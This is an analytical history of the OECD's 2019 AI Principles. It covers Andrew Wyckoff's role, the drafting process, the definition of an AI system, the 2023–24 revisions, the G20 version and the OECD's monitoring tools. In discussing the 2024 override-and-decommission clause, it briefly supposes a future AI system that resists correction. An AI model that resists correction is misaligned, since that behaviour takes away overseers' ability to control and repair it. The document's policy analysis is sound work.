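# Andrew Wyckoff at the OECD and the making of the 2019 AI Principles

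## Wyckoff's post and how the OECD makes a standard

Andrew Wyckoff ran the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from July 2009 to July 2023. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly high-income countries that compare policies and negotiate common standards on subjects as varied as bribery, export credits and tractor testing. In May 2019, when it had 36 members, its governing Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation sets out the ten OECD AI Principles, five for everyone who builds or runs AI and five for governments. A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

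Wyckoff's staff served the committee that proposed the Recommendation, but neither he nor they had a vote on it. How much of the result is attributable to him depends on what an OECD director may decide. The OECD's rules leave a director a good deal of influence but almost no formal power.

### What a Recommendation commits a country to

Twenty countries signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960. Article 5 (*Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, 1960) allows the organisation to take decisions that bind its members, make recommendations to them, and enter into agreements with members, other states and international bodies. All these acts come from the Council, where each member has one vote.

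The OECD has produced around 500 legal instruments since its creation, according to its annual update on standards (OECD, 2025). About 270 are in force, and the vast majority are not legally binding. The binding ones include the Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty, and the Codes of Liberalisation, which are Council Decisions. Some of the best-known OECD standards are not legal instruments. For example, the Council "noted" the package of political commitments against corporate tax avoidance but never adopted it.

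Recommendations are the most common kind of OECD instrument. The explanatory notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe them as "not legally binding" but a "political commitment" that Adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. An Adherent is any country that has signed up, whether or not it is an OECD member. A government that adheres to the AI Recommendation publicly accepts the principles and can expect its peers to ask what it has done with them. It does not promise to pass any particular law or meet a deadline, and the OECD's founding treaty contains no penalty for a member that does nothing.

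The verbs in the AI text follow the same scale. The Council "recommends" actions to Adherents, "calls on" companies and other AI actors, "invites" other countries to join, and "instructs" only its own committee.

The OECD says its members carry out its non-binding standards to a high degree because the standards rest on evidence, every member has agreed to them, and toolkits and periodic reviews help afterwards. The OECD is judging its own work here, and its own records give some reason for caution. In 2016 the Secretary-General, who heads the OECD's staff, ordered a check of all its standards. The OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) reports that committees went through 267 instruments and that in July 2017 the Council scrapped 32 of them, about one in eight, as outdated. Nobody had followed up on some instruments since their adoption, or since a first report a few years later. A Recommendation's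 legal form therefore doesn't determine whether it shapes national policy for decades or is forgotten.

### From evidence to adoption

Three layers of the OECD take part in making a standard. The Council, which consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes the decisions. Ministers take the ambassadors' places once a year. More than 300 committees and groups work below the Council. By the OECD's count, their meetings draw around 40,000 people a year, many of them officials from national ministries. The third layer is the Secretariat, the permanent staff of about 3,300, whose directorates report to the Secretary-General.

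Work on a standard usually starts in the Secretariat, where economists, lawyers and statisticians collect data, compare what countries are doing and organise conferences. A director has the most freedom at this stage, because he manages the people who frame the questions and write the reports. His control over money and subjects is limited, since the Council approves the budget and committees discuss a two-year programme of work. The digital committee (the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, the Digital Policy Committee since) went further than most and listed its planned standards in the draft programme, which the OECD review cited as good practice. Its delegates could therefore know about a planned standard well before there was a text.

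A report can lead to a standard only if a committee of government delegates gives a mandate. The digital committee gave one for AI in May 2018, when it agreed to set up an expert group on principles, with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. A director can argue for a mandate and time the evidence to support it, but cannot grant one. The OECD's treaty gives the Secretary-General, not a director, the right to put proposals to the Council or a committee.

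Drafting gives much of the initiative back to the staff. Under the OECD's terms of reference for its present network of AI experts, staff in Wyckoff's old directorate nominate the chairs of each expert group and select them in consultation with member countries. They prepare the agendas with those chairs, can bring in more experts where an interest is unrepresented, and write the reports. They must reflect the group's deliberations accurately and stay neutral where the experts disagree. These terms are more recent than the 2018–19 expert group, so they suggest how the OECD usually works but don't record how that group worked. Still, whoever writes the first draft has real power, even with a duty of neutrality, because they decide which sentences everyone else has to argue about.

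Experts in the network may settle for "rough consensus", in which a broad majority overrides a minority. For governments to adopt a recommendation, Article 6 of the treaty requires the "mutual agreement of all the Members", unless the members unanimously agree otherwise for a special case. Any one government can therefore block a recommendation. If it abstains instead, the others can still adopt the text, but the text does not apply to the member that abstained.

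The OECD considers this rule a strength, reasoning that a country that has had to agree to every line feels committed to the whole. But wording that one country cannot accept has to be removed or made vague enough for that country to accept. At this stage a director can only broker agreement, by suggesting wording or finding out privately what a delegation would accept. Delegates approved a draft on AI at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, after consulting other OECD bodies.

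Only the Council can adopt a standard. The Secretary-General chairs it when ambassadors meet, but only the members vote. The Council designates a chair each year for its ministerial sessions. Ministers adopted the AI Recommendation on 22 May 2019, a year after the committee's mandate. The OECD still uses this process for new technologies. In June 2025 it listed a Recommendation on quantum technologies among the work that two of its committees had begun. The OECD (2026) reported that the Council welcomed the finished text at the ministerial meeting of June 2026.

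After a standard is adopted, the committee has to report on it. Older instruments typically called for one report after five years and further ones "as appropriate", so in practice there might never be a second. Since January 2019 the standard clause has required a report within five years and then at least every ten. The AI Recommendation, adopted four months after that change, required the committee to report after five years and regularly from then on. The remaining weakness is that the committee that proposed the standard also writes the report assessing it, and the delegates who approve the report come from the governments whose conduct it assesses.

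### The director's job

A director at the OECD is an international civil servant. The Council appoints the Secretary-General and the deputies, and the Secretary-General appoints the rest of the staff, including directors. Under Article 11 of the treaty, staff may neither seek nor take instructions from any government. A director is therefore independent of the countries he serves, but they control his budget and decide what happens to his staff's work.

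Wyckoff described the job in his CV, *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, published by Brookings, the Washington think tank where he became a non-resident fellow after retiring. He had a budget of 20 million euros a year and 200 staff, equal to about one in sixteen of the Secretariat's present employees. His directorate supported six committees and eleven technical working parties. It also housed two bodies with their own membership, one of them the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). AI was one of many subjects the directorate covered, along with consumer protection, industrial policy, research funding and excess capacity in the steel industry. The staff who handled AI were all in the digital economy policy division.

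He had headed that division, under an earlier name, from April 2005 to October 2008. It dealt with telecommunications, cybersecurity, privacy and online fraud, and under him it prepared a 2008 ministerial meeting in Seoul on the future of the internet economy. A decade earlier, as a senior economist, he had helped organise a ministerial conference on electronic commerce in Ottawa, with 30 ministers and 450 participants. From 1999 to 2005 he ran the directorate's division for economic analysis and statistics.

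Only the CV gives exact dates for his term. It lists him as deputy director for two months at the end of 2008 and as director from July 2009, with nothing for the first half of 2009. The OECD's profile page, *Andrew Wyckoff*, puts his time as director at "more than a decade", which fits fourteen years but would also fit eleven.

Earlier in his career, from October 1994, Wyckoff managed the information technology programme at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on new technologies. He had 40 people working on 13 studies of subjects such as data encryption and wireless telephony. Soon after he arrived, Congress moved to abolish the office. He took part in the campaign to save it, then drew up scenarios for budget cuts, and finally helped to close it in 1995. The OECD directorate that he later ran was similar, a body of analysts with no authority of its own, whose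 survival depended on whether politicians found its work useful. But according to his Brookings biography, *Andrew Wyckoff*, the directorate "expanded substantially" during his tenure and added expertise on data governance and AI.

His successor, Jerry Sheehan, came from the US government. The National Library of Medicine's *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023) announced in April 2023 that Sheehan, a specialist in open science, would take over the directorate, and he started that July. He had worked at the OECD as a senior economist from 2000 to 2006 and, according to a speaker's biography, MWC Barcelona's *Jerry Sheehan*, had also chaired one of its working parties on innovation. The handover date matters for credit because the Council revised the AI Recommendation in November 2023 and again in May 2024, both in Sheehan's time.

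### How AI reached the agenda

The first push came from the Japanese government. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu, the first such meeting in about twenty years according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Two weeks earlier, The Japan Times (2016) had reported, from unnamed sources, that the Japanese minister Sanae Takaichi would present eight principles for AI research at the meeting and call for deeper discussion involving organisations such as the OECD. She did present the principles, which included human control over networks of AI systems and respect for human dignity and privacy. The Japan Times (2016) wrote from the meeting that Takaichi felt her colleagues generally supported further talks.

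The ministers agreed to a modest proposal. In slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, Tsuchiya (2018) described it as one for the G7 to lead international discussion, with a view to guidelines for AI research and development as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The eight principles were only a tentative draft, which the Japanese side had handed round beforehand. The later OECD text would also have a short list of principles and no legal force. The OECD was an obvious place to take the idea. In their joint declaration, the ministers looked forward to an OECD ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Cancún that June ("The World and Japan" Database, 2016).

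The OECD took up the subject the same year with a Technology Foresight Forum on AI, followed in 2017 by an international conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Meanwhile, its staff surveyed the technology, its likely economic and social effects, and what governments were already doing about it. This was the evidence stage, when a directorate can act without asking delegates to agree on a text. The order of events here follows the OECD's own timeline in the slide deck *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024), which lists the G7 meeting in Japan first and the foresight forum second.

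Wyckoff's influence is easier to see in the "Going Digital" project, which his directorate led. The OECD's digital committee had tended to handle digital questions, while tax, jobs, education and trade each had its own committee. Going Digital was meant to treat the digital transformation as a matter for the whole of government. It ran in four two-year phases, starting with a broad assessment and narrowing to projects on AI and data governance. His Brookings biography credits the project with several OECD instruments, including the AI Principles, a Recommendation on broadband and a 2022 declaration on government access to personal data held by companies.

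That credit is plausible but rather generous in the case of the AI Principles. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation traces the work to the 2016 forum and the 2017 conference and does not name Going Digital, although the OECD did publish the expert group's membership list on the project's web pages. The project probably helped less directly, because it gave the directorate a standing reason to work with other departments on digital subjects. Those contacts would have been useful because the Recommendation touches on jobs, human rights, research and competition, and the digital committee consulted other OECD bodies before approving the draft.

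In 2023 Japan awarded Wyckoff the Order of the Rising Sun, according to his CV for promoting "digital economy policy and other policies of Japan through the OECD". The treaty forbids OECD staff to take instructions from a government, but they can still share its aims. The citation does not mention AI, so it is evidence that Wyckoff worked closely with the country that first raised the subject, but it does not show who had the idea.

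## Drafting the 2019 AI Principles and what they ask

### The expert group

In May 2018, the digital committee gave a group of experts the task of working out what the principles should cover before governments negotiated a text. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, alongside a congress on AI policy. It held its fourth and last meeting in February at the World Governments Summit in Dubai.

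The OECD's list of the group's members has 55 names. National delegations supplied 31 of them and the European Commission two, together three-fifths of the total. The American delegation had three officials, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they didn't belong to the OECD, but no one came from China.

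The OECD's business advisory committee had four seats, and its delegates included people from IBM and Microsoft. Trade unions had two seats, and the engineers' association IEEE had one. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, was one of two civil society delegates. The remaining 13 members were "invited experts", including Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI; Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics unit at DeepMind; and researchers from Harvard and MIT.

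Neither Wyckoff nor any of his staff is on the list. The Secretariat's present rules for expert groups would suggest that it chose the invited experts. If so, choosing them was probably its best chance to influence who was in the group.

Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's science ministry, chaired the expert group. He also chaired the digital committee, which would receive the group's proposals. With Min chairing both and so many government delegates taking part, the experts were unlikely to propose something that governments would reject outright.

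Two subgroups did the technical work. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecoms regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French computing institute INRIA moderated the other, on the life cycle of an AI system. The subgroups' main products were a definition of an AI system and a description of its stages, from design and data collection to testing, deployment and monitoring. The Recommendation gives duties to "AI actors", which it defines as the people and organisations that play an active role in that life cycle. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* points out that the life cycle leaves out some of the people AI depends on, such as those who label its training data.

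### From the experts' draft to adoption

Governments moved quickly once the experts had finished. The digital committee held its special meeting in March 2019, a month after Dubai, and ministers adopted the text about ten weeks later. According to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the final principles. The OECD's account of the negotiation doesn't mention any disputed passages or objections from any country.

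The change is visible only in the definition of an AI system. The OECD published the group's report, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, in November 2019, six months after adopting the Principles. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's definition and traces it to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the experts' version, an AI system is machine-based, works towards objectives it has been given, and affects its surroundings through its predictions, recommendations or decisions. It perceives an environment, turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

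The adopted text keeps the first part of the definition and drops the three steps, which makes it shorter and ties it less closely to one way of building AI. It also narrows "objectives" to "human-defined objectives", which turned out to be a mistake, and governments removed "human-defined" four years later.

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 members adopted the Recommendation, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. That made 42 countries, according to the OECD announcement reprinted in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), though Wyckoff later wrote that there were 44 in 2019. Russia had taken part in the experts' discussions but did not sign. Singapore did not sign in May 2019 but had signed by December 2023, when there were 46 Adherents.

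### The ten points

In the 2019 version, the first five points are for everyone involved with AI, and the other five are for governments.

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. People should use AI for ends such as extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
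3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Those it affects should be able to understand the outcome, and to challenge it if it harms them.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable safety risks. AI actors should manage risks at every stage and keep records that allow others to trace how a system reached a result.
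5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles.
6. Investing in research and development. Governments should consider long-term funding for AI research, including research on its social and legal effects, and for open datasets that are representative and protect privacy.
7. Fostering a digital ecosystem. Governments should widen access to computing infrastructure and data. One suggested means is the data trust, through which people or organisations manage shared data together.
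8. Shaping an enabling policy environment. Governments should consider letting developers test systems in controlled settings, and should adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition.
9. Building human capacity and preparing for changes in work. Governments should teach people the skills to use AI, support workers it displaces, and aim for a fair spread of the benefits.
10. International co-operation. Governments should work together on technical standards and on statistics that allow comparison between countries.

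Few of these ideas were original. *From What to How* (2019) describes the Recommendation as only the latest of more than 70 documents on AI ethics that companies, governments and academics had produced in the previous three years. But governments had not agreed on a common list before. Those that now did included the Trump administration, whose endorsement *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) records.

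The list is also friendlier to industry than a summary of its values might suggest. None of the ten points forbids any use of AI, and the eighth recommends that governments review regulation to encourage innovation rather than to increase protection.

### Two systems, two definitions

All ten points depend on what counts as an AI system. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that the drafters defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because it is a more tangible subject for policy. The Council revised the definition in November 2023, four months after Wyckoff left.

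| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | makes outputs | infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | the same, plus content |
| Effect | influences "real or virtual" environments | can influence "physical or virtual" environments |
| Variation | in autonomy | in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment |

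A program that gives judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, based on age and criminal record, easily meets most of the 2019 definition of an AI system. It runs on a machine, its developers chose the objective, and its output is a prediction. Whether it influences the world is doubtful, because the judge passes sentence.

The expert group answered this with a scheme, set out in the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, in which an AI system has sensors that collect data, "operational logic" that turns the data into an output, and actuators that act on the output. Sensors and actuators can be people, so here the judge is the actuator. Sun and colleagues object to this scheme, using the similar case of a credit score. On a strict reading of the scheme, scoring software is not a complete AI system without the bank employee who grants the loan. If the employee is included,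 the "system" is part human, which isn't what most people mean by the term.

The adopted definition avoids the problem by leaving out actuators. The 2023 wording is safer still, because it only requires that an output "can influence" an environment. On a plain reading, the sentencing program is an AI system even if a judge ignores its score.

A chatbot is harder to fit into the 2019 text. Its developers train a language model to imitate human writing and then adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers. Nobody writes down the full set of goals that result. The OECD used ChatGPT as its example of a system with implicit objectives of this kind. Under the 2019 definition, a company could have argued that such objectives were not "human-defined" and that the Recommendation therefore did not cover its product. The OECD still maintains that one can always trace a system's objectives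 back to a person who started its development. But it also accepts that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the training data, which is hard to reconcile with calling those objectives "human-defined".

The chatbot's output raises a similar difficulty, because a poem written at a user's request is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The OECD says "content" is technically a subset of those three, so the 2019 text already covered it. A language model does produce text by predicting one word after another, but few legislators or judges would call a poem a prediction. Adding "content" therefore changed little in theory, but it removed an obvious legal argument that generated text fell outside the definition.

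The reference to adaptiveness matters more for the sentencing program. Suppose a court checks the program for racial bias before using it, and the supplier then keeps retraining it on new cases. The OECD warns that later adaptation can invalidate assurances given at deployment, and that it is much harder to give assurances about every future version than about a program that does not change.

The new definition includes systems built from hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data. It still doesn't sharply separate AI from other software, and the OECD says the two lie on a continuum with no "clear red line" between them. A sentencing program that only adds up points from a fixed table would be a borderline case.

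The digital committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with its Working Party on AI Governance, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD moved quickly partly because the EU was writing its own AI law and the OECD wanted the definitions to match.

### The 2024 revision

Ministers revised the rest of the text on 3 May 2024, after the committee's first five-year review. In the review, the OECD (2024) concluded that the Recommendation was still fit for purpose overall but needed additions, mostly because of generative AI. Ministers added references to misinformation, intellectual property and environmental sustainability. They also added privacy and human rights to the title of the second principle.

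The 2019 safety principle already required systems to function properly under "foreseeable use or misuse". Under the revised second principle, AI actors should also have safeguards against uses outside a system's intended purpose and against misuse, whether intentional or not. For a chatbot, that would include deliberately using it to produce propaganda and relying on it for medical advice it was never meant to give.

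The most important addition is that mechanisms should exist for people to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The 2019 text said only that a decision to retire a system could come at any point in its operation. The OECD linked the new clause to discussions at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about humans losing control over AI.

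That origin is a little awkward for the OECD, because its *Evolving with innovation* presents the principles as dealing with tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The clause is broad enough to cover both a sentencing program with a faulty data feed and a future system that resists correction. But it does not make anyone in particular responsible for building the mechanisms, and it applies only "as appropriate". The OECD's description of the proposal a week and a half before adoption did not contain those two words.

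Other edits arguably weakened the text. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot work as intended, the advocacy group CAIDP criticized the revision for retreating on the right to contest adverse decisions and on algorithmic bias. A comparison of the two versions supports much of this criticism.

Under the 2019 principles, a defendant given a high risk score, for example, should be able to challenge it "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. In the 2024 version, the plain information is meant to help people understand an output, and AI actors need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". It may now also include the sources of the data. People should still get information that enables them to challenge the output, but the text does not say that this information must be plain. The purpose of the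 plain information therefore changed from challenging an output to understanding it, although *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the opposite change.

The charge about bias is partly right. In the recommendation on research, "inappropriate bias" became "harmful bias", which is hardly weaker and perhaps clearer. In the passage on managing risks, however, unqualified "bias" became "harmful bias", which is narrower. The OECD's reason was that the concern is only with bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. The revision also moved non-discrimination and equality to the front of the list of values, though the new order adds no duty.

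Some of the changes only moved text between principles. The duties to keep traceable records and manage risks went from the safety principle to the accountability principle because they apply to all the principles. Giardini and Fritz had sorted 74 regulatory requirements from national AI rules by the OECD principle each one served. After the move, accountability's share rose to 32 percent, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, although neither country's rules had changed. Measures of compliance that count laws under each principle can therefore change even when the laws don't.

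The 2024 text also takes over the OECD's standard timetable for reviews, which makes the committee's next report due by May 2029.

### The dispute over broad wording

Four of the first five principles in the 2019 text say that conduct should be consistent with the "state of art", and three of the five recommendations to governments include the phrase "as appropriate". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. In 2024 the OECD also added "as appropriate" to the first five principles, in the clauses on overriding systems and on co-operation between companies.

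The OECD defends this flexibility as practical because countries differ in their laws, cultures and resources, and a non-binding text lets each carry out the principles in its own way and at its own pace. The drafters similarly avoided the word "ethics" because they thought its meaning varied too much between cultures, and preferred terms such as fairness and transparency. That reasoning is only partly convincing, since people disagree about fairness too. But governments did sign, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) says nobody had anticipated that 42 countries would agree on such strong language, though it predicts that each will apply it differently.

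In a 2019 opinion article for The Hill, Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, argued that broad principles could have an effect without universal compliance. She wrote that if a few powerful countries turned the principles into national policy, they could influence the multinational companies that lead AI development, and through them the rest of the world. The OECD's favourite precedent is its privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding and now underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

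Critics doubt that principles alone change behaviour. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* (2021) calls adherence to such principles "fragmented at best" and says they lack effective enforcement. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that the requirement for systems to "function appropriately" already gives people a basis for challenging products that cannot do what their makers promise, but that the principles should also say explicitly that nobody should deploy such products.

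Sun and colleagues object more specifically that open wording, though acceptable in a voluntary standard, causes trouble once legislators copy it into binding law. Their main example is the boundary between an AI model and an AI system, which the OECD's later papers blurred further by using "model" in several incompatible senses. The distinction matters if one company trains a language model, another builds a chatbot on it, and the law gives them different duties. The OECD says its definition deliberately leaves questions of liability to each jurisdiction. That is reasonable for the OECD, but legislators who borrow the definition still have to settle those questions, which are the hardest part of writing the law.

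Broad wording is easiest to defend in the definition and the general values, because governments with very different legal systems could accept them, and they fixed the definition within weeks when it proved faulty. It is harder to defend in the duties that place a burden on AI actors, such as explaining a decision or being able to shut a system down. A supplier of sentencing software could give a defendant no plain explanation, say that one was not "feasible", and still claim to follow the principles.

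## Putting the Principles to use and measuring the result

### The G20's version

Less than three weeks after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, which held the G20 presidency that year. The G20 (2019) statement of 9 June lists three Japanese ministers as chairs, one of whom ran the ministry that had brought AI to the G7 in 2016.

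*G20 AI Principles* (2019), an annex to the ministers' statement, repeats the OECD's ten points almost word for word. It leaves out the OECD's definitions, including that of an AI system, and the OECD Council's instruction that a committee monitor the results. The G20 "supports" the five principles for those who build and run AI, but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

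When the G20's leaders met in Osaka in late June, they promised to take a "human-centered" approach to AI. They also welcomed the principles, which they described as non-binding. A government that welcomes a text publicly approves of it but accepts no duty to act or report. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, lists the Osaka commitment with the "welcome" clause in square brackets and only the human-centered approach outside them.

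The language later became firmer. In 2020, ministers supported both halves of the list, and each promised to advance it "in accordance with national priorities", according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) reports that the leaders reaffirmed the principles as recently as November 2025. In *AI and the G20*, Stal argues that the summits in Riyadh, Rome and Bali restated old commitments without adding concrete steps.

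The G20 mattered mainly because of its membership. China and Russia, which are outside the OECD, now accepted a text under which AI actors should respect human rights and "democratic values". G20 members produce 85 percent of world GDP and have about two-thirds of the world's population, according to CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, so the OECD's wording reached far beyond its members. In December 2023 China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa had still not signed the Recommendation itself, so the G20 list was the only version they had accepted.

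This agreement is poor evidence of shared values, because the Chinese and Russian governments both describe their own systems as democratic and nothing in the text contradicts them. It did give diplomats a shared vocabulary, which is useful in later negotiations.

### The observatory and its experts

In July 2019 the OECD's digital committee decided to set up a standing network of AI experts. The network first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, and on the second day the OECD opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. The OECD (2020) described both as part of the second phase of Going Digital, so there is more reason to credit that project with the observatory than with the Principles. Wyckoff introduced the observatory at the launch, and two members of his staff, Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset, explained how it worked.

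Its centre is a database of national AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to fill in a structured survey. For each policy, the official enters a description, the budget, the target groups and the instruments used, such as grants or regulation. Users can then compare countries. An official writing rules for court software, for example, can look up what others have tried. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said at the launch that this was exactly what policymakers needed, because they have to cite foreign examples when they argue for a policy at home.

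The network advises the OECD but makes no decisions. It began with representatives of 30 countries, the European Commission, business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, plus experts the Secretariat invited. By 2024 it had more than 400 members in six groups. One early group studied national policies and in 2021 produced the OECD's first report on how governments were applying the Principles.

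The formal Working Party on AI Governance took over from that group in March 2022. The OECD says its members are mostly the national officials responsible for AI policy. They also oversee the observatory's data work. Unlike outside experts, these officials can act on what they learn from each other, but they also have an interest in how their own countries look.

### A film recommender and a sentencing tool

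The Principles apply to all AI systems alike, so they do little to help a government decide which systems need rules. In February 2022 the OECD published its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems to tell systems apart. Wyckoff has explained the need for it using the examples of a system that recommends films and one that helps judges with criminal sentences. *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022) sets out the framework's five dimensions, which the table applies to both examples.

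| Dimension | Film recommender | Sentencing tool |
|---|---|---|
| People and planet | viewers can ignore it | defendants cannot opt out and may lose their liberty |
| Economic context | entertainment, where a failure disrupts little | criminal justice, a critical function |
| Data and input | viewing history, constantly updated | criminal records, which may reflect biased policing |
| AI model | usually learns from data | learns from data or follows hand-written rules |
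| Task and output | personalises a list, with no human check | forecasts reoffending for a judge who decides |

The film recommender may well be the more sophisticated system, and it acts with more autonomy, since nobody reviews its suggestions. The sentencing tool still needs far more scrutiny because of the people it affects and the setting in which it is used. A law that regulated AI by technical complexity or autonomy alone would put stricter rules on the film recommender than on the sentencing tool.

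The framework also links each dimension to particular people. For a sentencing tool, data collectors answer for the criminal records, developers for the model, and operators for the setting in which it runs. If the tool gives biased scores, an investigator can use these links to work out whose part of the system caused them.

The framework describes a system without rating its risk, but Wyckoff listed a method for risk assessment among the next steps. At each stage of a system's life, someone would define which principles and people are at stake, assess the risks, reduce them, monitor the results and have them verified. The assessment would include harm to society, because many small risks can add up to a big one. The film recommender might then be judged differently, because steering what millions of people watch may be harmful even if one bad suggestion is not.

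### The incidents monitor

Wyckoff's slides also proposed a common way to report AI incidents. His staff presented a first concept in November 2022, and the OECD set up an expert group on the subject in January 2023, six months before he left. The resulting AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from the international news media, because many incidents become public only there.

Perset and Aranda (2024) compared more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws before writing the definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. For example, a biased score from an AI system is an incident if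 it leads a court to violate a defendant's rights, but a hazard if the court discovers the bias while testing the system.

Unlike the policy database, which records intentions, the monitor records harm. Its totals are hard to interpret because a rise could mean that AI is doing more damage, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. The monitor also misses harm that no newspaper reports, such as a biased score from an AI system.

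### What the 2024 review counted

The OECD's five-year review, which went to ministers in April 2024, relied mainly on the policy database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the 46 Adherents and the European Union. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The staff also used two earlier reports and a questionnaire they sent to the working party's delegates in December 2023.

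The number of Adherents has hardly changed since. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and the OECD now counts 47. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) mentions ten non-member countries, which with the OECD's 38 members would make 48, but the OECD's own figure is the earlier total plus one.

The review concluded that Adherents were carrying out the Recommendation, and for each of the ten points it found that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents". A count of initiatives is weak evidence for this, because governments report their own policies and the total rises whenever another country starts reporting or an official fills in the survey more thoroughly. The review's examples range from Korean school textbooks on AI ethics to EU research funding of a billion euros a year. Some initiatives count towards several points, so the totals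 for research, digital infrastructure and skills alone come to about 890, more than the 850 that Adherents and the EU had reported altogether.

A bigger problem is that some of the review's examples predate the 2019 Principles and so cannot have been responses to them. Its examples of transparency include a 2016 French law on the algorithms that government uses and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, from the same year. Other examples, such as Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, were still bills.

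The OECD used the questionnaire to ask governments directly what difference the Principles had made. Most of those that replied reported benefits, such as guidance for their national strategies and a common basis for working with other countries. But some results rest on very few replies, with 17 for the chart of the greatest opportunities from advanced AI and seven for the chart of the main risks. The OECD nonetheless wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks.

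The governments' complaints are more informative than their praise, since they had little reason to invent problems. Some governments found the values-based principles too general to turn into practical measures, and others lacked expertise or money. Several wanted the OECD to help turn the Principles into technical standards and certification. One said it might take more work to establish whether the Principles were effective, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems.

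The review contains no case of a company or public agency changing or withdrawing an AI system because of the Principles. It does describe rules that ought to change conduct. It reports that Dutch public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use algorithms, and that Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system. These duties do more for someone facing an official decision than a national strategy does, but the OECD does not show that either government imposed them because of the Recommendation.

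### Borrowed wording in other people's rules

The OECD has better evidence that it has influenced how others write their rules. The most important case is the EU's AI Act, which according to the OECD uses the revised definition of an AI system. A company has no duties under the Act for software that falls outside that definition.

The EU devised the Act's duties itself. The Act bans some uses of AI and requires suppliers of high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before selling them, while the OECD's ten points contain no bans and no system of approval. The EU also influenced the OECD, which hurried its revision partly so that the two definitions would match. Perset and Aranda drew on the EU's proposed definition of a serious incident when they wrote their own.

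The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the same definition in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its negotiators also borrowed the OECD's simplified description of an AI system's life cycle. They finished negotiating in mid-March 2024, about seven weeks before OECD ministers adopted that description. Many governments belong to both organisations, so officials may have reused wording they had just worked on in Paris.

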